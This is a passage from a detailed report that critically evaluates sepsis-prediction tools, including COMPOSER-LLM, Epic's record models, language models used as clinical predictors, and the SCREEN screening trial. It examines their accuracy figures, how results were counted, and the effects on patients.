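| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 | 25.1% |
| With signs of sepsis from the notes | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 | 36.3% |
| With signs of sepsis and of 18 similar conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 | 58.2% |
| Language model asked directly about sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | not reported | not reported |

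Sensitivity barely changed across the first three versions, so the gain in PPV did not come from missing more cases. Shashikumar and Nemati report that the main test group had 1,320 visits, 16.3% of them with sepsis. These figures imply that COMPOSER alone flagged about 540 patients without sepsis, and the full system about 140. With the full system, staff would have had to check about two flagged patients to find a real case, instead of more than four with COMPOSER alone.

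Some of that gain comes from the way the team counted. For patients with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but for patients without it, an alert counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. A patient with heart failure for whom sepsis ranked third could therefore set off an alert under the system's own rule without counting as a false alarm. This affects only the version that ranks conditions, so the rise from 22.6% to 31.9% is a safer estimate of what the notes contributed. The further rise to 52.9% combines a real benefit from considering other diagnoses with an unknown gain from generous counting.

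### Why 53% is not comparable with Epic's 12%

In a post about *COMPOSER-LLM*, the developers compare its PPV of 58% with 10% to 15% for commercially available models. The comparison is misleading because the patients were so different.

The San Diego team included only emergency patients whose COMPOSER score passed 0.5 at least once, who had not yet received antibiotics and who had a clinical note. It excluded anyone who already had sepsis when predictions began, two hours after triage. Between 16% and 18% of the remaining patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% of the hospital stays in the Michigan study of Epic's first model. COMPOSER alone had a PPV of 22.6% in the main San Diego group, not much better than the 16.3% that would have come from flagging every patient.

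Excluding patients who never scored 0.5 or higher mainly affects sensitivity. These patients cannot trigger an alert, so leaving them out removes missed sepsis cases but no false alarms. The 72% is therefore a share of only the sepsis cases that COMPOSER scored at 0.5 or higher, and the share of all sepsis cases in the emergency departments must be lower if any septic patient stayed under 0.5. A hospital-wide study has to count those patients too. To catch 72% of all cases, it would need a lower threshold, which would bring more false alarms and a lower PPV.

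Excluding patients who had already received antibiotics avoids some of the leakage that affected Epic's first model. But a physician may write "possible pneumonia" in the notes an hour before ordering antibiotics, and the system looks specifically for a suspicion of bacterial infection, so some of the improvement may come from doctors' own judgement.

One analysis suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Shashikumar and colleagues looked separately at patients for whom doctors ordered both a blood culture and antibiotics within six hours of each other. Doctors already suspected infection in all these patients, so suspicion alone could not distinguish them. Adding the notes still raised the PPV from 55.4% to 80.1%, while sensitivity stayed at about 75%. The notes could have shown how strongly the doctor suspected infection, but they probably also contained facts about the patient that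 COMPOSER lacked.

### The false positives and the direct question

Two physicians reviewed the charts of 50 patients whom COMPOSER-LLM had flagged but who did not meet the definition of sepsis. They agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert. The developers conclude that most of these alerts would have been useful, and in their post they report an "effective" PPV above 80%.

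This evidence is weak. Both reviewers were study authors. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the system sends an alert only if it finds a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes, so the reviewers were largely confirming that it had applied its own rule. They also looked for a suspicion of infection, which is not the same as an infection, although parts of the paper treat the two as equivalent. The result does show that many false alarms were not absurd. In 83% of the false positives in the main test, the patient's actual diagnosis was among the five the calculators ranked highest. Five conditions picked at random from the 19 would include a given diagnosis about 26% of the time.

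The last row of the first table shows the team's results for a language model without the calculators. The team gave Mixtral the same kind of passages and asked whether the patient had sepsis, but only for scores from 0.5 to 0.75. Higher scores still triggered alerts automatically. Even with those alerts, sensitivity was only 34.4%.

With Mixtral, a modest model, separate questions about signs worked much better than one question about the diagnosis. This test doesn't show that language models cannot judge sepsis. The prompt asked whether sepsis was present in the current admission, but the team scored the answers on whether it would develop within 48 hours, so an accurate "no" could count as a missed case. Mixtral is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

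### COMPOSER-LLM in use

UCSD had been using COMPOSER's alerts since December 2022, and an earlier study linked them to fewer deaths from sepsis. In August 2024 it switched to COMPOSER-LLM. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), an abstract presented that May, compares the periods before and after the switch at the same two emergency departments. It treats "no infection suspected", one of the standard responses to the alert, as a sign that staff found the alert unhelpful.

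| | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to July 2024 | August 2024 to March 2025 |
| Alerts | 2,539 | 1,978 |
| "No infection suspected" | 25% to 30% | 18% to 22% |
| Median time to antibiotics | 140 minutes | 112 minutes |

The fall in "no infection suspected" was statistically significant after adjustment for season, patients' other illnesses and the number of emergency visits, but the change in time to antibiotics was not. The abstract presents the second result as evidence that the extra step did not delay treatment, which matters because the language model cannot help until someone has started a note. However, the middle half of patients in the second period received antibiotics in anywhere from 32 to 280 minutes, and with times varying that widely, a modest delay for some patients could have gone unnoticed.

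The drop in unhelpful responses is also smaller than it could have been. For most uncertain cases, the new system sends an alert only if the notes mention or imply a bacterial infection, so staff should seldom reply that nobody suspects one. About a fifth of responses still said this, though some of them may have been to alerts from scores above 0.75, for which the system doesn't check the notes.

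COMPOSER-LLM produced about 247 alerts a month over eight months, up from about 127 a month over 20 months with COMPOSER. The abstract does not explain this near doubling. The earlier test gave reason to expect a decrease, since adding the notes had cut the number of flagged patients by more than half. If the counts are comparable, "no infection suspected" responses rose from roughly 35 a month to roughly 50, even though their share fell.

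The two studies' alert counts may not be comparable. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reported 235 alerts a month for COMPOSER's first five months, nearly twice the average the abstract gives for a period that includes those months. Either alerts fell steeply after April 2023 or the studies counted different things. A hospital deciding whether to copy the system would need to know which, because the total number of alerts affects staff as much as the share that are false.

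### More information or a broader model

COMPOSER-LLM's gain over COMPOSER came from information in the clinical notes, which a general language model extracted in a limited role. COMPOSER never received the same facts in another form, such as tick boxes or word counts, so the comparison does not show that the general model's breadth contributed to the gain.

Shashikumar and Nemati replaced Mixtral, which has about 47 billion parameters, with Llama-3 8B, a newer model with 8 billion. In the version that considers only signs of sepsis, the smaller model had a sensitivity of 70.3% and a PPV of 32.5%, compared with 72.1% and 31.9% for Mixtral. Renting a machine to run Llama cost $1.21 an hour, compared with $5.67 for Mixtral. Judging from this comparison, a bigger model seems to add little when the task is to find a stated sign in a short passage.

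These tests all come from the team that built the system, at two emergency departments in one health system. Other groups have used language models in the same limited role for different problems. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* (Schipper, Belgers and colleagues, 2026), a small open model extracted 16 findings from Dutch emergency notes for a narrow model that predicts appendicitis. The narrow model's AUROC was 0.911 with the language model's answers and 0.917 and 0.924 with those of two emergency physicians. The test had only 68 patients, so the differences are uncertain. Still, the narrow model apparently works about as well when a person enters the findings by hand, which suggests that the language model mostly saves labour. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues, 2025), language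 models extracted signs from the admission notes of 104,248 patients about as accurately as physicians reading the records.

Much simpler methods can also extract a lot from notes. In *Creating an automated trigger for sepsis clinical decision support*, Horng, Sontag and colleagues (2017) tried to identify infections among 230,936 emergency visits in Boston from what nurses recorded at triage. Their program counted how often each of about 15,000 words appeared and marked negations, so that "no fever" did not count as fever. A linear classifier then gave each word a weight, with words such as "cellulitis" and "pneumonia" raising the score and "laceration" lowering it.

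| Inputs | AUROC for infection |
|---|---|
| Vital signs and demographics | 0.67 |
| The same, plus the patient's main complaint | 0.83 |
| The same, plus the nurse's full triage note | 0.86 |

Most of the gain came from the patient's main complaint, usually a phrase of a few words. The program had no broad medical knowledge, but the complaint gave it a fact missing from the vital signs. Its task was easier than COMPOSER's, however, because it had to detect any infection that emergency doctors later diagnosed rather than predict organ failure.

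Other studies of text in sepsis models have mostly had similar results. *Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning* (Yan, Gustad and Nytrø, 2021) reviewed nine of them and found that models using both text and structured data generally did better than those using structured data alone. The studies were too different to combine into one estimate.

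The benefit depends on how early the model makes its prediction. Goh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data*, sorted the words in doctors' notes at a Singapore hospital into 100 topics and added them to a narrow model. The topics raised the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.15 for predictions 12 to 48 hours before sepsis but made little difference within six hours of it. By then, blood pressure and laboratory results showed most of what the doctors had written. The test group had only 87 patients with sepsis. The exact hours are also uncertain because the study dated sepsis from the patient's transfer to intensive care.

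Clinical notes also add little when the structured data already contain the decisive facts. Hixon, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models Does Not Improve Model Performance*, tried to predict which patients with sepsis had bacteria resistant to common antibiotics, using records from ten hospitals. For infections that began before admission, a model using structured data had an AUROC of 0.85, and the best language model reading admission notes had 0.74. Combining them did not significantly improve performance. The structured data included earlier infections and resistant organisms, which a doctor would look for first.

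A general model is much easier to extend than word counts or tick boxes. To add a sign to COMPOSER-LLM, a developer writes its name into the prompt, without collecting labelled notes or asking nurses to fill in another field. This eases McCarthy's main worry about narrow systems, which was the difficulty of adding to the facts they can use. But someone still has to think of each addition. Cancer is on the team's list of conditions that resemble sepsis, so the calculators could in principle have considered it for Melissa Beebe's patient with leukaemia. A transfusion reaction is not on the list, and a note explaining that a fever followed a transfusion would not lead the calculators to rank that explanation above sepsis.

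## General models in place of narrow ones

COMPOSER-LLM kept its narrow model and used a language model only for uncertain scores. A hospital could go further and replace the narrow model with a general one. One candidate is a record model, which learns from the coded charts of millions of patients to predict what comes next in a chart. The other is a large language model, which learns from text and can answer a doctor's questions in ordinary words.

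### A chart as a sequence of events

To build a record model, developers turn each chart into a chronological list of coded events, such as visits, diagnoses, drug orders, test results and the gaps between them. Curiosity, Epic's newest record model, has a vocabulary of 14,704 codes (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026, *Curiosity-0826-4B*). Low-dose aspirin is represented by three codes, which narrow from anti-clotting drugs to aspirin itself. A numerical blood result becomes the name of the test and one of 30 ranges.

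The model then learns to predict each event from the ones before it, a stage that developers call pretraining:

loss = −[ln P(e2 | e1) + ln P(e3 | e1, e2) + ...]

Here e1, e2 and so on are the events in one patient's chart, and P is the probability the model gave to the event that actually came next. Suppose a patient has a blood sugar test soon after a new diabetes prescription. If the model gave that test a probability of 40%, the step adds about 0.9 to the loss. If it gave 5%, the step adds about 3.0. Nobody has to label the data, because the chart already records what happened next. Epic trained Curiosity on the charts of 172 million patients.

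A hospital can get a particular prediction out of such a model in two ways. CLMBR, a record model from Stanford, condenses a patient's history into a list of numbers, and the hospital fits a small logistic regression to those numbers, using past patients whose outcomes it knows. Curiosity instead simulates the patient's future. It draws the next event at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the chart, and repeats. Epic's researchers ran 60 such simulations per patient for most of their disease predictions. If 12 of the 60 contain a heart attack within two years, the predicted risk is 20%. This is called a zero-shot prediction because the model never trained on examples of that particular task.

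The resulting percentage is a frequency among simulations, and Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) warns that it need not match the frequency among real patients. It is also imprecise. If an event occurs in 1% of a patient's simulated futures, there is a 55% chance (0.99^60) that none of 60 simulations contains it and the model reports a risk of zero. *EveryQuery*, by Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, gives this imprecision and the amount of computing required as reasons to drop simulation. Its model takes a patient's history, a code and a length of time, and predicts directly.

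### Record models against gradient-boosted trees

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, compared Comet, an earlier version of Curiosity, with narrow models on 78 tasks. For each task they trained regressions, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, and compared Comet with whichever did best. Comet matched or beat the narrow model on most tasks. Its AUROC for readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best narrow model. But it did worse than the narrow models on every diagnosis tested for patients changing their cholesterol treatment, and the researchers could not explain why.

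Curiosity has since reached an AUROC of 0.799 on readmission. Epic's older narrow tool for readmission has a pooled AUROC of 0.70 in outside studies, though on different patients. All the results for Comet and Curiosity come from Epic's own researchers. Nagarathnam and colleagues tested on held-out patients but not on held-out hospitals, so their test does not cover a hospital that is new to the model. This matters less for the 310 or so health systems whose records are already in Cosmos, the Epic database behind both models.

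Independent tests of record models often use EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford patient records. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists AUROCs for several models on it, including these:

| Outcome | CLMBR | Gradient-boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.848 | 0.799 | 0.701 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.751 |
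| New diagnosis of pancreatic cancer | 0.813 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| New diagnosis of coeliac disease | 0.557 | 0.723 | 0.758 |

CLMBR was better at predicting what would happen around a hospital stay and worse at predicting some new diagnoses, where a few specific facts may matter more than the patient's overall history. It also had an advantage because it was trained on Stanford's records.

Even CLMBR's lead on hospital outcomes depends on how good the competing narrow model is. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, sorted diagnoses and drugs into 388 groups, counted how often each group appeared in a patient's most recent year and in earlier years, and gave the counts to gradient-boosted trees or to TabPFN, a model for small tables. On eight outcomes from EHRSHOT, predicted at each patient's earliest eligible visit, these count-based models had the highest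 AUROC on five and CLMBR had it on none. On the other three, the best was a system in which a language model summarised the coded record and a text classifier made the prediction from the summary.

### A new hospital and a small sample

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model performed worst when it moved to other hospitals, so a general model has the most to offer when a model has to work at a new hospital. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*. They evaluated CLMBR, which Stanford had trained on 2.57 million patients, at a children's hospital in Toronto and an adult hospital in Boston. They compared it with gradient-boosted trees trained at each hospital on eight outcomes, including death, a long stay, readmission and low blood sugar.

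| Average over eight outcomes | Local trees | CLMBR | CLMBR with further pretraining on local records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Toronto | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| AUROC, Boston | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Calibration error, Toronto | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Calibration error, Boston | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, so 0.015 means predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. CLMBR's lead in AUROC was statistically significant only after further pretraining, but its calibration was significantly better either way. In both cases, Guo and colleagues fitted the small final regression to local patients with known outcomes. The study therefore supports combining a general model with local retraining, but does not show that breadth makes local data unnecessary.

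The benefit was clearest when there was little labelled data. After further pretraining, CLMBR needed only 128 labelled patients, fewer than 1% of the total, to match trees trained on all of them. An earlier version of the paper, *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023), reports that with four labelled patients in Toronto, CLMBR averaged 0.652, while the trees averaged 0.53, hardly better than chance. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model pretrained on Taiwanese records and tested on EHRSHOT. With eight examples of each outcome, the model's area under the precision-recall curve for long stays was 0.333, against 0.295 for boosted trees. With all the training data, the trees were slightly ahead, at 0.532 to 0.517.

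This advantage is useful for rare conditions. In Toronto, only 92 children developed low blood sodium, and the local trees had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.957 for CLMBR with further pretraining. The advantage matters less for adult sepsis, because a large health system has thousands of past cases.

A new hospital also uses codes that the general model was not trained on. CLMBR's vocabulary did not cover many local codes, so it processed 51% fewer coded events in Toronto than a record model built there, and 31% fewer in Boston. It still did well on average in Toronto, but a doctor reading its prediction could not tell whether the skipped events included the decisive fact. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports a mismatch of more than 20% between its model's codes and EHRSHOT's before the researchers aligned them.

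Writing out the codes as text avoids the problem, but it may not work better than careful alignment. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) compared a text-based model with a narrower one that used matched inputs, transferring both between hospitals. After retraining on 10% of the new hospital's data, neither model did consistently better.

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports the strictest transfer test. Delphi-2M's developers trained it on data from 0.4 million British volunteers, then ran it on data from 1.9 million Danes without any local fitting. It predicts rates for more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing single-disease models. But it forecasts disease over years, and a model may transfer more easily to Denmark's national health records than to a hospital's live data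 feed.

### What a record model would bring to sepsis

None of these tests of record models includes sepsis, and Curiosity in its present form is poorly equipped for it. Its only vital signs and body measurements are blood pressure, height, weight and body mass index, so it lacks temperature, pulse and breathing rate. It keeps at most one reading of each kind in any six hours. It includes drug orders but not whether a nurse gave the drug, and it does not use written notes. It has far more data on the patient's past than Epic's second sepsis model, but much less on the last few hours.

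Epic could add the missing measurements, but they would leave less room for the rest of the chart. Curiosity can take in 16,384 tokens at a time, and its developers dropped some of the blood pressure readings so that vital signs would not take up too much of that space.

The faults of version 1 could also return. A simulated risk of sepsis would by default be the share of simulated charts that contain a sepsis code, much like version 1's billing-code label. Doctors' suspicions could again affect the predictions, because Curiosity has a separate event for sample collection, before any result exists. A blood culture would enter the chart as soon as a worried doctor ordered one. Waxler and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about Comet, which flagged many diseases weeks before diagnosis. They did not test whether it had detected the disease or the investigation that doctors had already begun.

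The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records would also remain. Nagarathnam and colleagues point out that predicting what follows a treatment is different from estimating what the treatment causes.

Any future test on sepsis should include a well-built narrow model. *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021) pooled five intensive care databases from three countries and tested its model on hospitals it had not trained on. The average AUROC was 0.761, higher than the 0.67 for an American model tested in Berlin, though the patients and definitions differed. Training a narrow model at several hospitals may therefore recover some of the accuracy lost at new hospitals without making the model more general.

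### Language models as predictors

A language model can make the same kind of prediction if someone writes out the chart as text. Early results were poor. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than machine learning models trained on local data. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B had AUROCs between 0.528 and 0.627 on four hospital tasks without being trained for them.

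Later models do much better. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, tested 15 language models and 11 conventional ones. These are some of their AUROCs for death in hospital, using structured data from Boston:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| AdaCare, a narrow neural network, trained on all the data | 0.943 |
| GPT-4o, with an improved prompt and worked examples | 0.860 |
| GPT-5 | 0.813 |
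| AdaCare, trained on ten-shot samples | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o, with the improved prompt only | 0.762 |

A general model is therefore a reasonable choice for a hospital with almost no past cases, but a poor one for a hospital with thousands. Both GPT models are now well behind the best available, so the gap between general models and the fully trained model may have narrowed. Unlike AdaCare, the GPT models are also sensitive to how the prompt is written. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.10, but on another dataset GPT-5 was less accurate with the improved prompt than with the basic one. Changing the order or layout of the same facts also changed the results.

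*MedJev* (2026) describes a medical model that, without any local training, predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926. Gradient-boosted trees trained on labelled admissions scored 0.902, a difference within the range of chance. But the trees were better by 0.064 at predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit. This makes sense if severe illness looks much the same everywhere, while admission also depends on a hospital's beds and habits. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that long stays were the only outcome on which locally trained trees beat every version of CLMBR in both cities. General medical knowledge does not include facts about a particular hospital, and local training is still the obvious way to supply them.

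### Broader knowledge or more information

To tell whether a general model outperforms a narrow one because it has broader knowledge or because it has more information about the patient, researchers have to hold one of these constant.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with narrow models on the same kind of coded records. The language models summarised the records, the narrow models used counts from them, and the narrow models did slightly better overall. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics* tested how much knowledge of medical words helps by running one model on patients' records twice, once with each code written out in plain words and once with codes as bare symbols. The AUROC for death in intensive care was 0.887 with words and 0.772 with symbols, so what the model had learned about medical words from general text added about 0.11 for that model. This does not show that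 the model beat a narrow one, which can learn what a code implies from enough patients.

Written notes are a harder test, because a narrow model cannot read them directly. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which emergency department patients would return within nine days of leaving and need admission. One language model call summarised the notes and structured data, and a second made the prediction. They ran the study at Weill Cornell in New York with Gemini 2.5 Flash and at Vanderbilt in Nashville with GPT-5 mini.

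| Model | Inputs | AUROC, Weill Cornell | AUROC, Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Structured data | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Structured data | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Structured data and notes | 0.666 | 0.765 |
| Best language model | Structured data and notes | 0.746 | 0.789 |

A text model converted the notes into lists of numbers for the trees. At Weill Cornell, adding the notes in this form made the trees' predictions worse. Only the language model improved with the notes, which is some evidence that it interpreted them better. At Vanderbilt, a plain regression without notes did as well as any other model. The Vanderbilt sample had only 106 returning patients, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured records already contained most of the useful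 information.

The general model and the narrow one each caught patients the other missed. Among 231 returning patients at Weill Cornell, Gemini identified 30 whom the trees missed, and the trees identified 38 whom Gemini missed. The best Gemini version also used about 17,600 tokens (pieces of text) per patient. If a sepsis alert used as many for each score, a ward of 30 patients scored every 15 minutes would need about 51 million a day.

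Zhu and colleagues also gave both kinds of model the same two inputs, structured data and the discharge summary that a doctor writes at the end of a stay. For predicting readmission, the best narrow combination had an AUROC of 0.822 and GPT-5 had 0.738. GPT-5 reached 0.863 with the summary alone, so more context does not always help a general model. The same comparison for death in hospital means little, because a summary of a fatal stay will usually mention the death.

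No study here compares narrow and general models for sepsis when both can draw on the same notes. Such a study would need to give a boosted-tree model signs extracted from the notes, have a general model read those notes, and test both on the same patients. It would use only data from before the first order for a culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, to keep out as much of the doctors' own suspicion as possible. The San Diego test of COMPOSER did not give the narrow model signs extracted from the notes.

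### Physicians with a language model

An adviser can suggest diagnoses, point out a risk or recommend the next test without replacing a prediction. Researchers then have to measure what the doctor does with the advice. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that in 2024 a team led by Ethan Goh randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. Experts scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

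GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, 16 points above the physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30). Agarwal's radiologists also did not benefit from an AI that outperformed most of them. Goh's team suggested that the physicians using GPT-4 had written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives average times of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that was not significant.

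In a second trial, described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), but they also spent about two minutes longer on each case when using it, so part of the gain could come from extra thinking time. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit in a randomised trial among students, described in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*.

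Written cases leave out much of the problem of missing context, because whoever wrote them has already picked out the facts that matter. GPT-4's 92% measures how well it reasons from a good description, but on a ward somebody has to produce that description. If a nurse had typed that Adam Hart's patient had a dialysis catheter, a current language model would very probably have warned against giving a large volume of fluid. But the difficult part was noticing the catheter, and Hart had already done that. A model would have a better chance of helping the oncology nurse's patient with leukaemia, since that diagnosis was presumably in the chart.

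Software can depend less on what a doctor types if it reads the record as the visit proceeds. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported a test of such a system on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. It checked clinicians' entries and interrupted them only over serious concerns. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. The reviewers worked from the clinicians' notes, so better note-taking could account for some of the difference. The system still depended on what clinicians asked patients and wrote down.

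### Checking open-ended advice

A sepsis alert is either followed by sepsis or not, so a hospital can count hits and false alarms. Written advice can't be scored this way, because a single recommendation can name the right diagnosis, propose a sensible test and get a drug dose wrong, and someone has to decide how much each part matters.

Researchers usually ask clinicians to mark the answers, which is slow and not entirely consistent. Zhu and colleagues had five clinicians rate the reasoning behind the best language model's predictions. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.26 to 0.79 depending on the task and the quality they were rating. The best model for predicting readmission from discharge summaries had an AUROC of 0.876, but the clinicians gave its reasoning an average of only 2.8 out of 5 for accuracy and safety. A hospital might therefore do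 well using only this model's predictions, but its explanations could mislead a doctor who acted on them.

General models can also add facts that are not in the chart. Liu and colleagues used an automated check and found at least one unsupported clinical fact in about 24% of Gemini's summaries at Weill Cornell, most often a condition that the record did not mention. The smaller model Qwen3-8B added unsupported facts in about 22% of its summaries, and its predictions were worse. A narrow model can miss a fact or weigh it badly, but it does not give the next reader an invented diagnosis.

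Many tests of medical language models consist of exam questions, which would not reveal such errors. Stanford HAI cites a review in which only 5% of evaluations used data from real patients. Medical Economics (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark built from health records, case reports and consultations. Models scored lower on it than on exams, which the researchers attribute to a weaker grasp of the language clinicians use. Earlier models had the same problem. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023) reviewed more than 80 models built on medical records and concluded that the usual tests gave little evidence of their value to a health system.

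Stanford HAI proposes five checks for models of patient records: accuracy on rare as well as common events, calibration, the share of simulations that fail to finish, reliance on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes, and performance on very different patients without retraining. Epic's researchers discard unfinished simulations, which tend to be the longest and most eventful, so their estimates could leave out some of the likely courses of the sickest patients.

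These checks work because a record model's prediction eventually comes true or does not. A hospital can check a language model's advice in the same way if it restricts the model to fixed questions with recorded answers, as COMPOSER-LLM does with its list of signs. But the list again limits what the model can warn about, so the hospital loses much of what made a general model attractive.

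## From alert to patient outcome

A correct prediction helps a patient only if several other things happen. Somebody has to see the alert, agree with it and act sooner than they would have done anyway, and the action has to do some good. For a sepsis alert, the benefit is roughly a product:

lives saved = patients with sepsis × share flagged × share of alerts seen × share believed × share treated sooner as a result × fall in the risk of death

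Suppose 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 600. Staff read 80% of those alerts and agree with 70% of the ones they read, which leaves 336 patients. Half of them were about to get antibiotics anyway, so the alert speeds up treatment for 168. If earlier treatment lowers the risk of death by three percentage points, the alert saves about five lives. A perfect model that flagged all 1,000 would save about eight. The original model would save nine if staff read and believed every correct alert. In practice staff will believe a better model more readily, but better predictions still improve only some of the factors that determine how many lives are saved.

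Any step between an alert and a patient's outcome can fail. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a trial of an alert that offered nurses a short lesson on sepsis. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but nurses opened the lesson only 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

### A simple rule in five Saudi hospitals

The SCREEN trial tested one of the crudest predictors in use, the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), in 60,055 patients. qSOFA gives one point each for fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial's software raised an alert when a patient had at least two points within 12 hours.

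*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which ran on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021. The software ran on every ward from the start, but at first nobody saw its alerts. Then, about every two months, staff on five more wards, chosen in random order, began to see them. This stepped-wedge design suits a hospital that plans to switch a tool on everywhere. On the active wards, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's medical team. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the nurse and a doctor to acknowledge it.

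*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial, gives these outcomes, among others. The adjusted ratios compare screening with no screening.

| Outcome | Screening | No screening | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
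| New multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *Clostridioides difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The death rates in the two groups were nearly the same, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Adjustment was necessary because in a stepped-wedge trial most unscreened patients come from the early months and most screened patients from the late months, and in this trial the COVID-19 pandemic began in between. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of the screened patients and 5.2% of the others. The statistical model estimates the risk in each period and compares wards within periods, so its result could be wrong if the pandemic hit some wards much harder than others.

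The physician blog Sensible Medicine makes this objection in *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*. It also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died there counted as alive.

The size of the benefit is also hard to explain by the recorded changes in treatment. An adjusted reduction of 15% means about 165 fewer deaths in the screened group than the model expected. The alert flagged 4,299 patients in that group. Compared with flagged patients on the silent wards, about 330 more of them had an order for intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and about 370 more started a new antibiotic during their ward stay. One life saved for every two or three patients treated differently would be an extraordinary result for fluids and antibiotics. Staff may have helped in ways that nobody counted, such as watching flagged patients more closely.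 *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, another summary, reports that doctors judged sepsis to be present in only a third of cases and that deaths fell among patients with and without a documented infection. These findings are consistent with staff paying closer attention to patients in general, but also with an error in the adjustment.

The harms and the fall in deaths come from the same adjusted analysis, so it would be inconsistent to accept the fall in deaths and dismiss the harms. The ratio for kidney treatment implies roughly 200 extra patients on dialysis or a similar treatment. The rise in emergency calls is the least certain harm, since staff may have called for help more readily.

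### Faster treatment without a clear fall in deaths

Smaller trials have mostly measured how fast patients got treatment. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (2022), Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned patients in a Cleveland emergency department to standard care, either alone or with a sepsis flag in the record and a message to the department's pharmacist. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* confirms that the flag came from Epic's sepsis model. The trial ran in 2019, so it used version 1, which performed so poorly at Michigan.

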